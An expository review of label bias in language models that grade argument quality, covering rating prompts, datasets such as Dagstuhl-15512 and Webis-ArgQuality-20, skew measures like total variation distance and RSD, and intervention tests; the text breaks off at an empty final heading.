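# Label bias in language models that judge argument quality

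## Argument quality, rating prompts and label bias

Computational argumentation is the branch of natural language processing that studies how people argue, and one of its central tasks is judging how good an argument is. Researchers used to hire people to do this, but many now use large language models. They give the model an argument and a short list of permitted answers, called labels, such as low, medium and high, and the model returns one of them.

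Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, ran eleven language models through 46 argumentation tasks and then looked closely at the errors of a few. One of these was Mistral-22b, a model with 22 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. On two tasks that call for a quality grade, it returned the middle grade in 1,666 of 2,000 cases, or 83%. The arguments themselves varied a good deal. One of the two datasets holds debate-portal arguments on 16 topics, and human raters had divided their grades on it almost evenly between low, medium and high, as Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) found in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*

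Label bias is a model's tendency to give some labels more often than the items warrant, regardless of their content. Researchers detect it by comparing two distributions. The label distribution is the share of the model's answers that falls on each label. The reference distribution is the same measure for judgments that researchers trust, usually human judgments of the same arguments. The gap between the two is the skew, which several formulas can measure. Mistral-22b's grades show a middle-label skew, while a model that gives too many answers at the top of the scale has a high-label skew. When a model compares two arguments, it may choose "tie" too often (tie skew) or favor the argument in one of the two positions (side skew). A lopsided distribution alone doesn't prove bias, since a batch of middling arguments deserves mostly middling grades. Calling it bias implies a suspicion that the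 model would have given the same label to a quite different argument.

### What argument quality means

People argue to persuade an audience, to settle a dispute or to reach agreement, and an argument that serves one of these ends may fail at another. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) therefore surveys theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and organises their criteria into 15 dimensions: overall quality, three main dimensions, and eleven finer ones beneath those three. One of its examples is an argument against the death penalty on the grounds that everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life, which an execution violates.

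An argument has logical quality, or cogency, when its premises are believable, bear on the conclusion and together give enough reason to accept it. The death-penalty argument does well on cogency for anyone who accepts the right to life, because the conclusion then needs little further support.

Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is how well an argument persuades a particular audience. It covers the author's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness of style, and the order of the points. The same argument is clearly worded but may not persuade a reader shaken by a recent murder.

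Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, is how much an argument helps resolve the disagreement on terms the whole audience could accept. This includes answering foreseeable objections. The example is weaker here because it does not answer the view that a murderer forfeits the right to life.

The finer dimensions partly repeat one another at two levels. Local sufficiency, for instance, means having enough premises to support the conclusion, while global sufficiency means rebutting counterarguments well enough. Much of the judgment depends on the reader. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a debate about censoring *Huckleberry Finn*, the claim that Mark Twain captured the everyday English of the Midwest. The claim is plainly relevant, but one reader may accept it while another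 wants a tighter logical connection. Agreement between human raters is low, even among experts.

### Scale ratings, pairwise comparisons and their prompts

In scale rating, also called pointwise rating, the judge sees one argument at a time and places it on an ordered scale. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two arguments and names the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, argue for pairwise comparison with human raters. People seldom perceive the steps of a scale as equal, and without background knowledge they are unsure which grade to give. A comparison requires no shared scale. However, a set of *n* arguments contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so pairwise comparison can require many more judgments, which must then be converted into scores. This is usually done with the Bradley–Terry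 model, which gives each argument a strength γ such that the probability of argument *i* beating argument *j* is γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ).

A zero-shot prompt contains instructions and the item, nothing else. For a scale rating of cogency it could read:

> Rate how cogent this argument is. A cogent argument has believable premises that bear on its conclusion and give enough reason to accept it. Use one word: low, medium or high.
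>
> Argument: Schools should drop uniforms, because families pay for them and children outgrow them within a year.

A few-shot prompt also shows a few items with their labels already filled in:

> Rate how cogent each argument is. Use one word: low, medium or high.
>
> Argument: Zoos should close, because my cousin dislikes them. Grade: low
>
> Argument: City centres should ban cars, because cars are noisy. Grade: medium
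>
> Argument: Busy roads need separate cycle lanes, because a kerb keeps cars away from cyclists and painted lines do not. Grade: high
>
> Argument: Schools should drop uniforms, because families pay for them and children outgrow them within a year. Grade:

The pairwise versions follow the same pattern. Zero-shot:

> Which argument is logically stronger? Reply A, B or Tie.
>
> Argument A: Schools should drop uniforms, because families pay for them and children outgrow them within a year.
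>
> Argument B: Schools should drop uniforms, because uniforms are silly.

And few-shot, with one solved pair for each label:

> Which argument is logically stronger? Reply A, B or Tie.
>
> A: Zoos should close, because caged animals fall ill. B: Zoos should close, because they are zoos. Stronger: A
>
> A: Homework is bad, because I hate it. B: Homework is bad, because it cuts into sleep. Stronger: B
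>
> A: Buses should be free, because fares deter the poor. B: Buses should be free, because poor people cannot afford the fares. Stronger: Tie
>
> A: Schools should drop uniforms, because uniforms are silly. B: Schools should drop uniforms, because children outgrow them within a year. Stronger:

Published prompts differ from these sketches in ways that matter for the labels. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues gave the model the issue under debate, the stance, the argument and a definition of one dimension. They offered four options rather than three, with "high" listed first and "cannot judge" last. They also tried an expert and a novice wording of each definition. For local acceptability, the expert wording refers to premises that one may rationally believe, while the novice wording refers only to reasons that could be true. The pairwise tasks of Ajjour and colleagues don't allow ties, so the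 model has to say whether the first argument is "better" or "worse" than the second. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) allow A, B and Tie, and ask about one main dimension at a time.

The choice of examples also differs. Ajjour and colleagues draw four at random from the training data. They reason that their classification tasks have 3.13 labels on average, so each label gets about one example. But a random draw can leave some labels out of the prompt and include others twice. Ocampo and colleagues use three fixed examples per topic, one for each label. For A and for B, they take the pair in which that argument's human quality score exceeds the other's by the most. For Tie, they take the pair with the smallest score gap among those that people had called a tie.

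### Three datasets

The Dagstuhl-15512-ArgQuality corpus, which accompanied the 2017 taxonomy, has 320 arguments from online debate portals, ten for and ten against on each of 16 topics. Three experts graded every argument on all 15 dimensions as low, medium or high, or marked it as not assessable, for a total of over 14,000 judgments. They judged 16 of the 320 texts not to be arguments. The first release gave only the majority grade for each dimension. The second, according to the dataset record for *Dagstuhl-15512-ArgQuality* (2017), adds the mean and each annotator's grade. The choice among these grades affects any comparison with a model, because averaging three people's grades pulls the reference distribution towards the middle.

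IBM-Rank-30k, which Shai Gretz and colleagues published in 2020, is far larger, with 30,497 arguments that each have a quality score between 0 and 1 rather than a grade. To fit it into their benchmark, Ajjour and colleagues turned the scores into pairs. They matched each argument with a random one on the same topic and set the correct answer to "better" if the first had the higher score, and to "worse" otherwise. A tiny difference in scores therefore counts as much as a large one. Because the second argument is drawn at random, the two correct answers should come up about equally often, which makes a skew toward either answer easy to spot.

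Webis-ArgQuality-20, the corpus of Gienapp and colleagues, contains 1,271 debate-portal arguments on 20 topics and 13,952 pairs of them. Comparing every argument with every other on its topic would have taken roughly 40,000 pairs, so the team split the arguments into groups, arranged the groups in a ring and compared each argument only with those in its own group and the two neighbouring ones. A single crowdworker judged each pair for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, for about 42,000 judgments in all. According to Ocampo and colleagues, people chose A in 42 to 45% of cases depending on the dimension, B in about 41%, and a tie in 14 to 18%. These shares are the reference distribution for any model that judges the same pairs.

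### Label bias and other biases of model judges

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve biases of language models that act as judges. They include verbosity bias, which favours longer answers even when they are no better, and self-enhancement bias, which favours text the judge wrote itself. Both are reactions to something in the text being judged, whereas label bias is a property of the judge's answers, and either kind of bias can occur without the other.

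Length bias and label bias are separate, so a test for one can miss the other. If a judge always picks the longer of two arguments, and the longer one comes first in half of the pairs, its answers divide evenly between A and B. The label distribution then looks balanced even though length decided every verdict. A judge that rates every argument "medium" is insensitive to length but has as much label bias as possible. Ye and colleagues alter a text, for example by padding the weaker answer without improving it, and compute a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same. Where ties are allowed, a judge that answered "tie" to every pair would get a perfect score.

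A model's preference for its own text is easier to separate from label bias, because the three datasets above predate the use of chatbots and contain no text by the models under test. It does occur elsewhere. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT chose its own output 50% of the time, Claude 46.7% and Gemini 45.3%, with no names attached to the texts. (The "label" in that title is the name of the model shown beside a text, not the judge's answer.) In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), model judges of debate speeches distributed their scores differently from people even where they ranked the speeches in a similar order, which is compatible with label bias. But one of them, Qwen-72B, gave speeches by humans an average of about 4, much as people did, and speeches from one synthetic source about 1.5, almost two points below the average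 people gave them. Label bias alone cannot produce a gap between model and human scores for one kind of speech but not the other, so the gap depends on the speeches themselves.

Position bias, the tendency to favour answers in a certain position, is the hardest to separate from label bias. In an A/B task the argument called A normally comes first, so a surplus of A's may come from the letter or the position. Swapping the two arguments shows that the surplus does not follow the content, but A still comes first, so the letter and the position remain confounded. A second test separates them by labelling the first argument B and the second A. The letter is responsible if the surplus moves to the second position, and the position is responsible if it stays with the first.

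In *ArgBench*'s pairwise comparisons, "better" is both a favourable word and a vote for the first argument. Mistral-22b gave that answer in 2,669 of 3,000 zero-shot cases (89%), with 1,000 cases from each of three datasets. Even if it answered "better" for every pair from the other two datasets, it must have done so for at least 669 of the 1,000 IBM-Rank-30k pairs, where about 500 would be correct. Ajjour and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards positive labels. Results from Ocampo and colleagues count against a fixed preference for the first argument, which would otherwise explain the figure equally well. In their zero-shot comparisons of logical quality, a Mistral model of the same size chose B, the second argument, in 89.54% of pairs and A in 2.29%. The datasets and prompts differ, so the contrast does not isolate the cause, but it rules out a constant preference for the first argument.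 Tie answers avoid this ambiguity because they favour neither argument. With a prompt that included step-by-step criteria, the smaller Mistral-7B answered Tie in 92.06% of the logical comparisons, against 14.41% for people, which a preference for one side cannot explain.

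## How label bias is measured

The simplest measure of the gap between a model's label distribution and the reference distribution is total variation distance. Write *p*(*y*) for the share of the model's answers that fall on label *y*, and *q*(*y*) for the share in the reference. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

> *D* = ½ Σ |*p*(*y*) − *q*(*y*)|

*D* is 0 when the two distributions are identical and never exceeds 1. The sum is halved because every surplus answer on one label is a missing answer on another, so each mismatch is counted twice. *D* is therefore the share of the model's answers that would have to change label for the totals to match.

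This distance ignores the order of the labels. On a five-point scale, a judge that gives a tenth of the arguments a 4 instead of a 3 has the same distance as one that gives them a 5 instead of a 1. The signed mean shift accounts for order by numbering the labels and subtracting the reference mean from the model's mean. A positive value means the model is too generous on average, and a negative value means it is too harsh. Opposite errors cancel, however, so a judge that changes every low and high grade to "medium" may have a mean shift of zero.

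Entropy measures how concentrated the answers are:

> *H* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

The entropy of a judge's answers measures how evenly they are spread across the labels. It is 0 bits when every answer is the same. With three labels, it peaks at 1.58 bits, when each label gets a third of the answers. On a numerical scale, the standard deviation of the scores measures their spread. Neither figure shows which label the judge favours, since a judge that always answers "low" and one that always answers "high" both have an entropy of 0.

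### A worked example

Ocampo and colleagues publish the label counts for every pair in Webis-ArgQuality-20, for people and for twelve models. The table shows two of their set-ups for logical quality, Mistral-7B with the chain-of-thought prompt mentioned earlier, which sets out step-by-step criteria, and Llama-70B with a few-shot prompt. For the mean shift, A counts as 1, a tie as 0 and B as −1.

| Judge | A | B | Tie | Distance | Mean shift | Entropy |
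|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44.60% | 40.99% | 14.41% | – | – | 1.45 bits |
| Mistral-7B, chain-of-thought | 3.28% | 4.66% | 92.06% | 0.78 | −0.05 | 0.48 bits |
| Llama-70B, few-shot | 64.74% | 31.42% | 3.83% | 0.20 | +0.30 | 1.11 bits |

Mistral-7B's label shares differ from the human ones by 41.32, 36.33 and 77.65 percentage points. These differences add up to 155.30, and half of that is 77.65, or a distance of 0.78. Matching the human totals would require relabeling 10,833 of the model's 13,952 answers. A judge that always answered "tie" would reach a distance of only 0.86, because people call some pairs a tie.

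The mean shift gives the opposite impression. It is close to zero for Mistral-7B, because ties fall midway between A and B, but shows a clear lean towards A for Llama-70B. Entropy singles out Mistral-7B, but it doesn't distinguish a preference for ties from a preference for another label. With a few-shot prompt, the same model chose B in 94.64% of the pairs, and its entropy was similarly low, at 0.34 bits.

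Total variation distance also understates bias on rare labels. Llama-70B gave about a quarter as many ties as people did, yet this accounts for only 10.58 points of its shortfall. A ratio for each label makes the loss easier to see. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali social media posts, divides the model's frequency for a label by the human frequency. The models it tested applied the label for hateful content a fifth as often as human annotators did, a ratio of 0.20. For ties in the example above, the ratio is 6.4 for Mistral-7B and 0.27 for Llama-70B.

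The distance is less reliable on small samples. A judge that drew its labels at random in the same proportions as the human labels would still show an average distance of about 0.05 on 100 pairs, but less than 0.01 on 13,952 pairs. The human labels may also be biased. People chose A 503 more times than B, either because the better argument happened to come first more often or because people also favour the first argument. The distance treats the human split as correct in both cases.

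### When the totals match

A distance of 0 does not prove that a judge is free of label bias. Take an invented judge that labels 100 pairs and reproduces the human totals exactly:

| Human verdict | Judge says A | Judge says B | Judge says tie | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (45 pairs) | 38 | 0 | 7 | 84% |
| B (41 pairs) | 0 | 34 | 7 | 83% |
| Tie (14 pairs) | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 45 | 41 | 14 | |

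This is a confusion matrix, which cross-tabulates the judge's labels with the correct ones. Recall for a label is the share of items with that correct label that the judge gets right. The judge and people each call 14 pairs a tie, but the totals match only because the judge calls too many clear pairs ties and too few close ones.

Label counts can also make a perfect model look biased when the correct answers are unevenly distributed among the labels. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) therefore measures bias by the standard deviation of recall across labels (RStd) instead of by label counts. This assumes that the correct answers are in random positions. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) reports both RStd and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and correct label distributions, which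 averages the logarithm of the ratio between each label's shares in the two distributions. Unlike total variation distance, this divergence has no upper limit, and it can become very large when one distribution almost omits a label that the other uses.

Unequal recall doesn't prove label bias either. Ties may be harder to recognise than clear wins, so even a judge with no preference among the labels could have low recall for them. If errors from every row of the confusion matrix fall mostly in the same column, the judge probably favours that label. In the invented example they don't, so the judge is bad at ties but doesn't favour any one label overall.

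### The measures of Reif and Schwartz

Researchers used to infer label bias from how much a model's accuracy rose after a correction. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, proposed measuring it directly, with one measure for the probabilities a model gives to the labels and another for its final answers.

The measure for probabilities is called BiasScore. For each correct label, Reif and Schwartz average the model's probabilities over a set of held-out items that have that label. They then average the results across the correct labels, so that a common label counts no more than a rare one. If this gives p̂(*y*) for label *y*, and there are *k* labels, then

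> BiasScore = ½ Σ |p̂(*y*) − 1/*k*|

This is total variation distance again, but with equal shares as the reference.

The measure for final answers is the relative standard deviation of class-wise accuracy, or RSD. Let accᵢ be the accuracy on items whose correct label is *i* (in other words, the recall), and acc the accuracy on the whole test set. Then

> RSD = √[(1/*k*) Σ (accᵢ − acc)²] / acc

The invented judge above has an RSD of 0.59, even though its distance from the human totals is 0.

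Each measure can miss bias that the other detects. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% on every item, its BiasScore is only 0.05. But it always answers "yes", so it gets every "yes" item right and every "no" item wrong, and its RSD is 1 if the two are equally common. Conversely, a model's probabilities can favour one label while its accuracy is the same for every class. Reif and Schwartz warn that this hidden bias could produce errors on harder items, and they recommend reporting both figures.

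Both measures have drawbacks for argument grades. Equal shares are a reasonable ideal for "yes" and "no", but less so for an ordered scale. Suppose a judge is off by one grade in 30% of cases, whatever the correct grade, and errs upwards and downwards equally often when the correct grade is medium. Its errors on low and high arguments can only go to "medium", so the middle grade gets 43% of the answers. If each answer is treated as certain, the BiasScore is 0.10, although the judge has no preference for any label and its RSD is 0. RSD divides by accuracy, so it rises when a model gets worse even if the gaps between classes stay the same. Reif and Schwartz found a correlation of −0.74 between RSD and performance across different sets of prompt examples, and some of that correlation may come from this division.

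The survey covered ten models on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The models were Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral with 7 billion, and Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Prompts contained 0 to 16 solved examples. With two examples or none, all the Llama-2 models had an RSD of at least 0.6, and the base versions reached about 0.9. With eight examples, RSD fell to about 0.4, and further examples made little difference. BiasScore was as high as 0.25 with no examples and fell to about 0.05 for the best model and setting. The other models showed similar trends.

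Instruction training reduced label bias as measured by RSD but often increased it as measured by BiasScore. Reif and Schwartz take this to mean that the trained models became more confident about some classes than others. They also used the probabilities on the prompt's examples to correct the bias.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2023, and only six of the 279 tasks concern text quality. No one seems to have repeated the survey on current models, and later uses of its measures are not always comparable. For example, *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) uses the bias score to measure where DeepSeek models and Gemini 3 Pro put the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. It calculates the score from label frequencies instead of probabilities and omits the factor of one half, so the maximum with four options is 1.5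 instead of 0.75.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) is the nearest later survey and covers 41 versions of open-weight models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers use a different method, in which they reorder the options of every question and ask it again.

### Tests that change the prompt

Reordering is an intervention test, in which the experimenter alters something that should not affect the verdict, repeats the question and checks which answers change.

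The basic intervention for pairwise comparison is to swap the two arguments, which isolates the joint effect of position and letter. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders, without a tie option. In 70 pairs it chooses the same argument both times. In the other 30 it chooses the same label both times, so its preferred argument changes. If it chooses A in 24 of those 30 pairs and B in 6, A receives 59% of all answers. If it chooses A in 15 and B in 15, A receives 50%, and the label distribution looks unbiased even though the order decided 30% of the pairs.

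Ok and colleagues prove a general version of this. When every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness of the label shares is the product of two factors:

> standard deviation of label shares = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the label shares on only those questions. In the example with 24 and 6, the flip rate and the skew are both 0.3, and their product is 0.09, the distance between 59% and 50%. Both can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. Across the models and benchmarks, the flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95), while the skew followed the model's label prior, its preference for certain letters before the content has any effect. A single bias score combines the two, so Qwen2.5-72B on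 one benchmark and Llama-3.2-3B on another had almost the same score, although one had a high flip rate and a low skew and the other had the reverse.

*Look at the Text* (2024) avoids cancellation by measuring each question separately. It shuffles the options repeatedly and computes the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if the model always gives the same one. None of these versions detects tie skew, because the swap doesn't change a tie.

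When a judge rates a single argument on a scale, the prompt often lists the grades with a description of each, and an experimenter can reorder that list to test for position bias. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, used ten orderings of a five-point scale, with each score appearing twice in each position. A judge unaffected by position should then choose each position 20% of the time, whatever scores it gives. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position in 31.4% of cases and the first in 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favored the first, choosing it in 27.8%. To compare scales of different lengths, Xu and colleagues use Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 to 1. For *N* judgments on *n* options, it is √[χ²/(*N*(*n* − 1))], where χ² is the usual statistic for the deviation from equal shares.

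Renaming the labels isolates the effect of the letter, word or number used. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model whether film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It recognised 100% of the positive reviews but only 15% of the negative ones. The model could have been favouring positive words, the last option or the letter B. When they swapped the meanings of A and B, the model preferred "(B) Negative", which ruled out a preference for positive words. When they listed B first, it still preferred B, which ruled out a preference for the last option. When they replaced the letters with P and N, the model recognised 75% of the positive reviews and 96% of the negative ones.

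Half of the reviews were positive, so RSD fell from 0.74 to 0.12. Papadatos and Freedman conclude that the change seems to have removed the bias. By their figures, though, the model now called about 60% of the reviews negative, so a smaller skew remained in the opposite direction. The new letters are the initials of the two answers, which may have helped the model in a way neutral letters would not.

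Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, renamed the scores on a five-point scale. GPT-4o changed its score for 18.17% of the responses in one benchmark when letter grades replaced the numbers, and for 16.51% when Roman numerals did. These rates show that the names matter but not which names the model favours, so Li and colleagues also count how often it gives each score under each prompt. The rates also do not account for changes the model may make when the prompt stays the same.

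Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, do allow for this in their test, which reverses the scale. The descriptions stay the same, but 1 now means excellent and 5 means poor. The experimenter converts each reversed score *s* back with

> *s*′ = (lowest score + highest score) − *s*

so that on a five-point scale a 1 becomes a 5. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same result in both directions. The researchers also run the normal scale twice and subtract:

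> deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between normal and reversed runs

The subtraction matters because judges differ in how consistently they repeat their own scores. On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 agreed with themselves at similar rates after the scale was reversed, 80.8% and 81.9%. But when the normal scale was repeated, Gemma gave the same scores 97.7% of the time and gpt-5.4 only 86.2%, so their deficits were 16.9 and 4.2 percentage points. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, 34 of the 35 deficits were above zero, and 30 exceeded the 2-point margin the researchers set for noise. An unfamiliar scale could also make a judge less consistent without any bias toward particular numbers. Kim and colleagues checked this for GPT-4o-mini by running the reversed scale twice as well. The model was slightly less consistent on that scale, but averaging the two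 baselines still left a deficit of 23.39 percentage points.

Scale reversal tests whether a judge favors a number regardless of its meaning. On a five-point scale, a judge that always writes 4 will fail, because a 4 on the reversed scale means what a 2 meant on the original. A judge that always picks the description "excellent" will pass, however generous its ratings are. A judge that always writes 3 will also pass, because 3 is the middle of the scale in both directions. The test therefore cannot rule out a bias toward the middle label, and a judge with a strong one may look unusually reliable.

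The remaining test estimates the label prior by keeping the instructions and any examples but replacing the item with something empty. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) uses an empty string, "N/A" and a placeholder for a masked word, and averages the label probabilities over the three. The test doesn't show whether this prior also operates on real inputs. In settings where a model's answers had collapsed onto one label, correcting for the estimated prior repaired 6 of 12 cases for Llama-3 and 4 of 7 for Qwen3.5.

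Argument quality makes the test harder to interpret. An empty argument deserves a low grade, and two empty arguments deserve a tie, so these answers are not evidence of bias. Strings of random words, another common substitute, have the same problem. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, get around it by asking the judge for a random number within the score range, where no answer is more correct than another. They average the probability of each number over ten wordings of the request and compare it with equal shares:

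> *B*(*y*) = log(equal share) − log(average probability of *y*)

A negative value means that the model produces that number too readily. The bias may change when the model is judging something rather than picking random numbers, so Asato and colleagues also run a version with the rating task's instructions placed before the request for a random number. They find that the bias varies with the model, the task and the score range.

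## Ratings on a scale: drift to the middle and to the top

As far as they knew, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues were the first to test language models as raters of argument quality. Two models from 2023, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 and Google's text-bison@001 (a version of PaLM 2), graded the 304 texts in the Dagstuhl corpus that its experts had accepted as arguments, on all 15 dimensions. The researchers left out GPT-4 because of its cost. They also tried Llama 2, but the 7-billion-parameter version gave no grades, and the 13-billion-parameter version gave grades that looked random.

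### Expert and novice wordings

Each model worked from four prompts: an expert and a novice version, each with and without a request to explain the grade. The expert version contains the definitions that the corpus's three experts had used. The novice version contains simplified definitions, which the researchers wrote for 108 undergraduates who graded the same arguments. The two prompts that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues published side by side differ in more than the definition:

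| | Expert prompt | Novice prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The issue "Is TV better than books?" and the stance "No, it isn't" | The conclusion "TV is not better than books" |
| Name for the text | Argument | Reason(s) |
| Definition of clarity | 53 words | 23 words |
| Last line before the options | A question about how the model would rate the dimension | An unfinished sentence for the model to complete |
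| Options | High, medium, low, cannot judge | The same |

The researchers ran every prompt at least three times per argument and dimension, at a temperature of 0.3, which leaves only a little randomness in the output.

Pooled over all dimensions, the human grades were split almost evenly, although the students gave "high" more often than the experts did. GPT-3.5 matched neither group. Its grades were concentrated on "medium" with the expert prompt and leaned towards "high" with the novice prompt. PaLM 2's distribution was close to the human one, but it changed noticeably when the expert prompt also asked for an explanation. The paper shows the distributions in a bar chart without percentages, so readers can only roughly estimate the size of each skew. The skews are unlikely to be due to chance, because both models gave much the same grades when the researchers repeated a prompt.

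GPT-3.5's grades shifted between the two prompts even though the arguments and options were the same, so the model did not favour one grade regardless of prompt. A skew measured under one prompt therefore depends on both the model and that prompt. It is harder to say which part of the wording shifted the grades, because the definition, the names of the parts and the form of the question all changed at once.

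Some of the shift towards high grades may have been correct. The novice definition of clarity omits the expert requirement that the reader understand without doubt what the author argues and how. The novice definition of local acceptability is also easy to meet, since most reasons could be true. A rater who applied these easier standards faithfully would give more high grades, as the students did. But the novice definition of local sufficiency is not easier, since it requires that no other reason be necessary to reach the conclusion.

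The students' grades are an imperfect check on this. The students had less experience than the experts and were given simpler definitions, and either difference could explain their more generous grading. Some students didn't finish or graded the wrong arguments, and only 248 arguments had at least three sets of student grades. When an argument had more than three, the researchers kept the three that agreed best, which may have removed unusual grades and changed the shares.

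PaLM 2's resemblance to people is also less certain because it gave no grade in 4,972 cases, about 23%. GPT-3.5 gave none in 214 of 21,120 cases, about 1%. Most of PaLM 2's gaps came from content policies that blocked offensive arguments and arguments on graphic topics such as pornography. Its distribution of grades is comparable to the human one only if both leave out the same arguments. For example, if people had mostly graded the blocked arguments low, a close match with the full human distribution would mean that PaLM 2 graded the rest more harshly than people did.

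Both models are about three years old, so the grades they gave most often are weak evidence of which grades a current model would favour. The effect of wording is more likely to carry over to current models, and later work on essays also found it.

### Later ratings of arguments, speeches and essays

In *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication*, Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh (2025) used company earnings calls rather than debate portals. They took 2,184 arguments from the question-and-answer parts of 80 calls by Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft between 2015 and 2019. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 27 billion scored each argument's strength, specificity and persuasiveness from 0 to 2, and its objectivity as 0 or 1. The prompt describes every score in concrete terms. For example, a strength of 0 could mean a single doubtful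 premise, while a 1 requires at least two premises. The researchers ran each model three times at each of three temperatures and used the mean of the three runs as its grade.

At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3.1 gave the same grade as the human annotators in 64% of cases, Gemma 2 in 61% and GPT-4o in 54%. The models differed most on persuasiveness, where Llama 3.1 matched the annotators in 64% of cases, Gemma 2 in 52% and GPT-4o in 44%. Label bias could account for some of the mismatches, but these figures cannot show it, and the paper gives no counts per grade. If the annotators had given half of the arguments a 1 for persuasiveness, a judge that always answered 1 would have matched them more often than GPT-4o did. Averaging the runs could also skew the grades toward the middle, even if the models had no such bias.

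In a second experiment in the same study, Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh did count changes in grade. They told the models that the speaker was a man or a woman, added a prejudiced sentence to the prompt and had the models grade all the arguments again. Most grades stayed the same, and nearly all the others moved by one step. When told the speaker was a man, Gemma 2 changed its grades for up to about 450 arguments, mostly upwards. This bias depends on the speaker, so it isn't label bias, but in a label distribution it would look like a skew towards high labels.

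The result for debate speeches is clearer and contradicts a general drift to the top. In *Debatable Intelligence*, 23 models, including GPT-4.1, the reasoning model o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 631 opening speeches on 76 topics. The scale ran from 1 to 5 and measured agreement that the speech was a good opening speech for its side. Fifteen people had rated each speech in the same way. Models with more than 7 billion parameters generally gave lower scores than people did.

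The speeches explain part of this. Automatic systems from 2021 or earlier had produced at least part of 479 of them, and the stronger judges scored the fully artificial ones most harshly. Five of the best judges also scored 152 new speeches by GPT-4.1 and rated them above those of expert human debaters. The same judges would therefore seem much more generous if they scored recent speeches.

Persuasive school essays are closer to arguments than most of what language models grade, although a single grade also covers the quality of the writing. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five open-weight models score 24,728 such essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10. The scale ran from 1 to 6. A short prompt gave only the scale, and a longer one described what an essay needs for each score. The table shows the mean shift from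 the human scores:

| Judge | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | −0.66 | −0.44 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | −0.62 | −0.34 |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | −1.45 | −1.11 |
| GPT-OSS, 120B | −1.47 | −0.68 |

All five judges were harsher than people, and the full rubric made them all less harsh. It also widened the spread of the 70-billion-parameter Llama's scores, from a standard deviation of 0.72 to 0.91, compared with 1.01 for people. With the rubric, this judge's average score was close to people's, but it still used the ends of the scale too little.

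A more detailed prompt can also lower scores. All five judges gave lower scores with the full rubric on a second collection, which consists of essays by learners of English with separate scores for content, organisation and language. The skew can depend on the dimension. On a third collection, also by learners, the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the short prompt scored cohesion 0.12 points lower than people did and grammar 1.04 points lower. A distribution pooled over several dimensions, like the one for the Dagstuhl arguments, can hide differences of this size.

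Other essay judges drifted towards the middle. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), the open-weight model Gemma scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English-language test. It placed 60.1% of them in the medium band, compared with 54.3% for ETS, the organisation that runs the test. The skew was mild compared with that of Mistral-22b in *ArgBench*, where 83% of grades were in the middle, but it was uneven. Gemma placed 42.3% of the essays that ETS had rated low in a higher band.

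*MADRAG* (2026), a system for scoring essays, was tested on cases in which at least one human rater had given the lowest or highest possible score. Simpler set-ups missed the reference score by more than 1.5 points on average, and their scores erred towards the middle of the scale. The selection of cases probably contributes to this, because an essay that one rater gave the lowest score may be merely weak, and an accurate judge would then also give it a more moderate score.

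*ArguAgent* (2026) tests more recent models in a system that scores students' arguments in science and technology classes. People placed 22 responses at level 4. GPT-5.2 also placed 22 there, but people had put only 14 of those at that level. GPT-5.1 used the label too rarely, for 13 responses, 10 of which matched the human rating. Both models had a prompt that the researchers had revised after studying where human raters disagreed. Such revisions produced 89% of the total improvement in scoring, and newer models only 11%. Full label distributions for 2026's frontier models on arguments are harder to find, and much of the recent evidence comes from material other than arguments.

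### Ratings of other material

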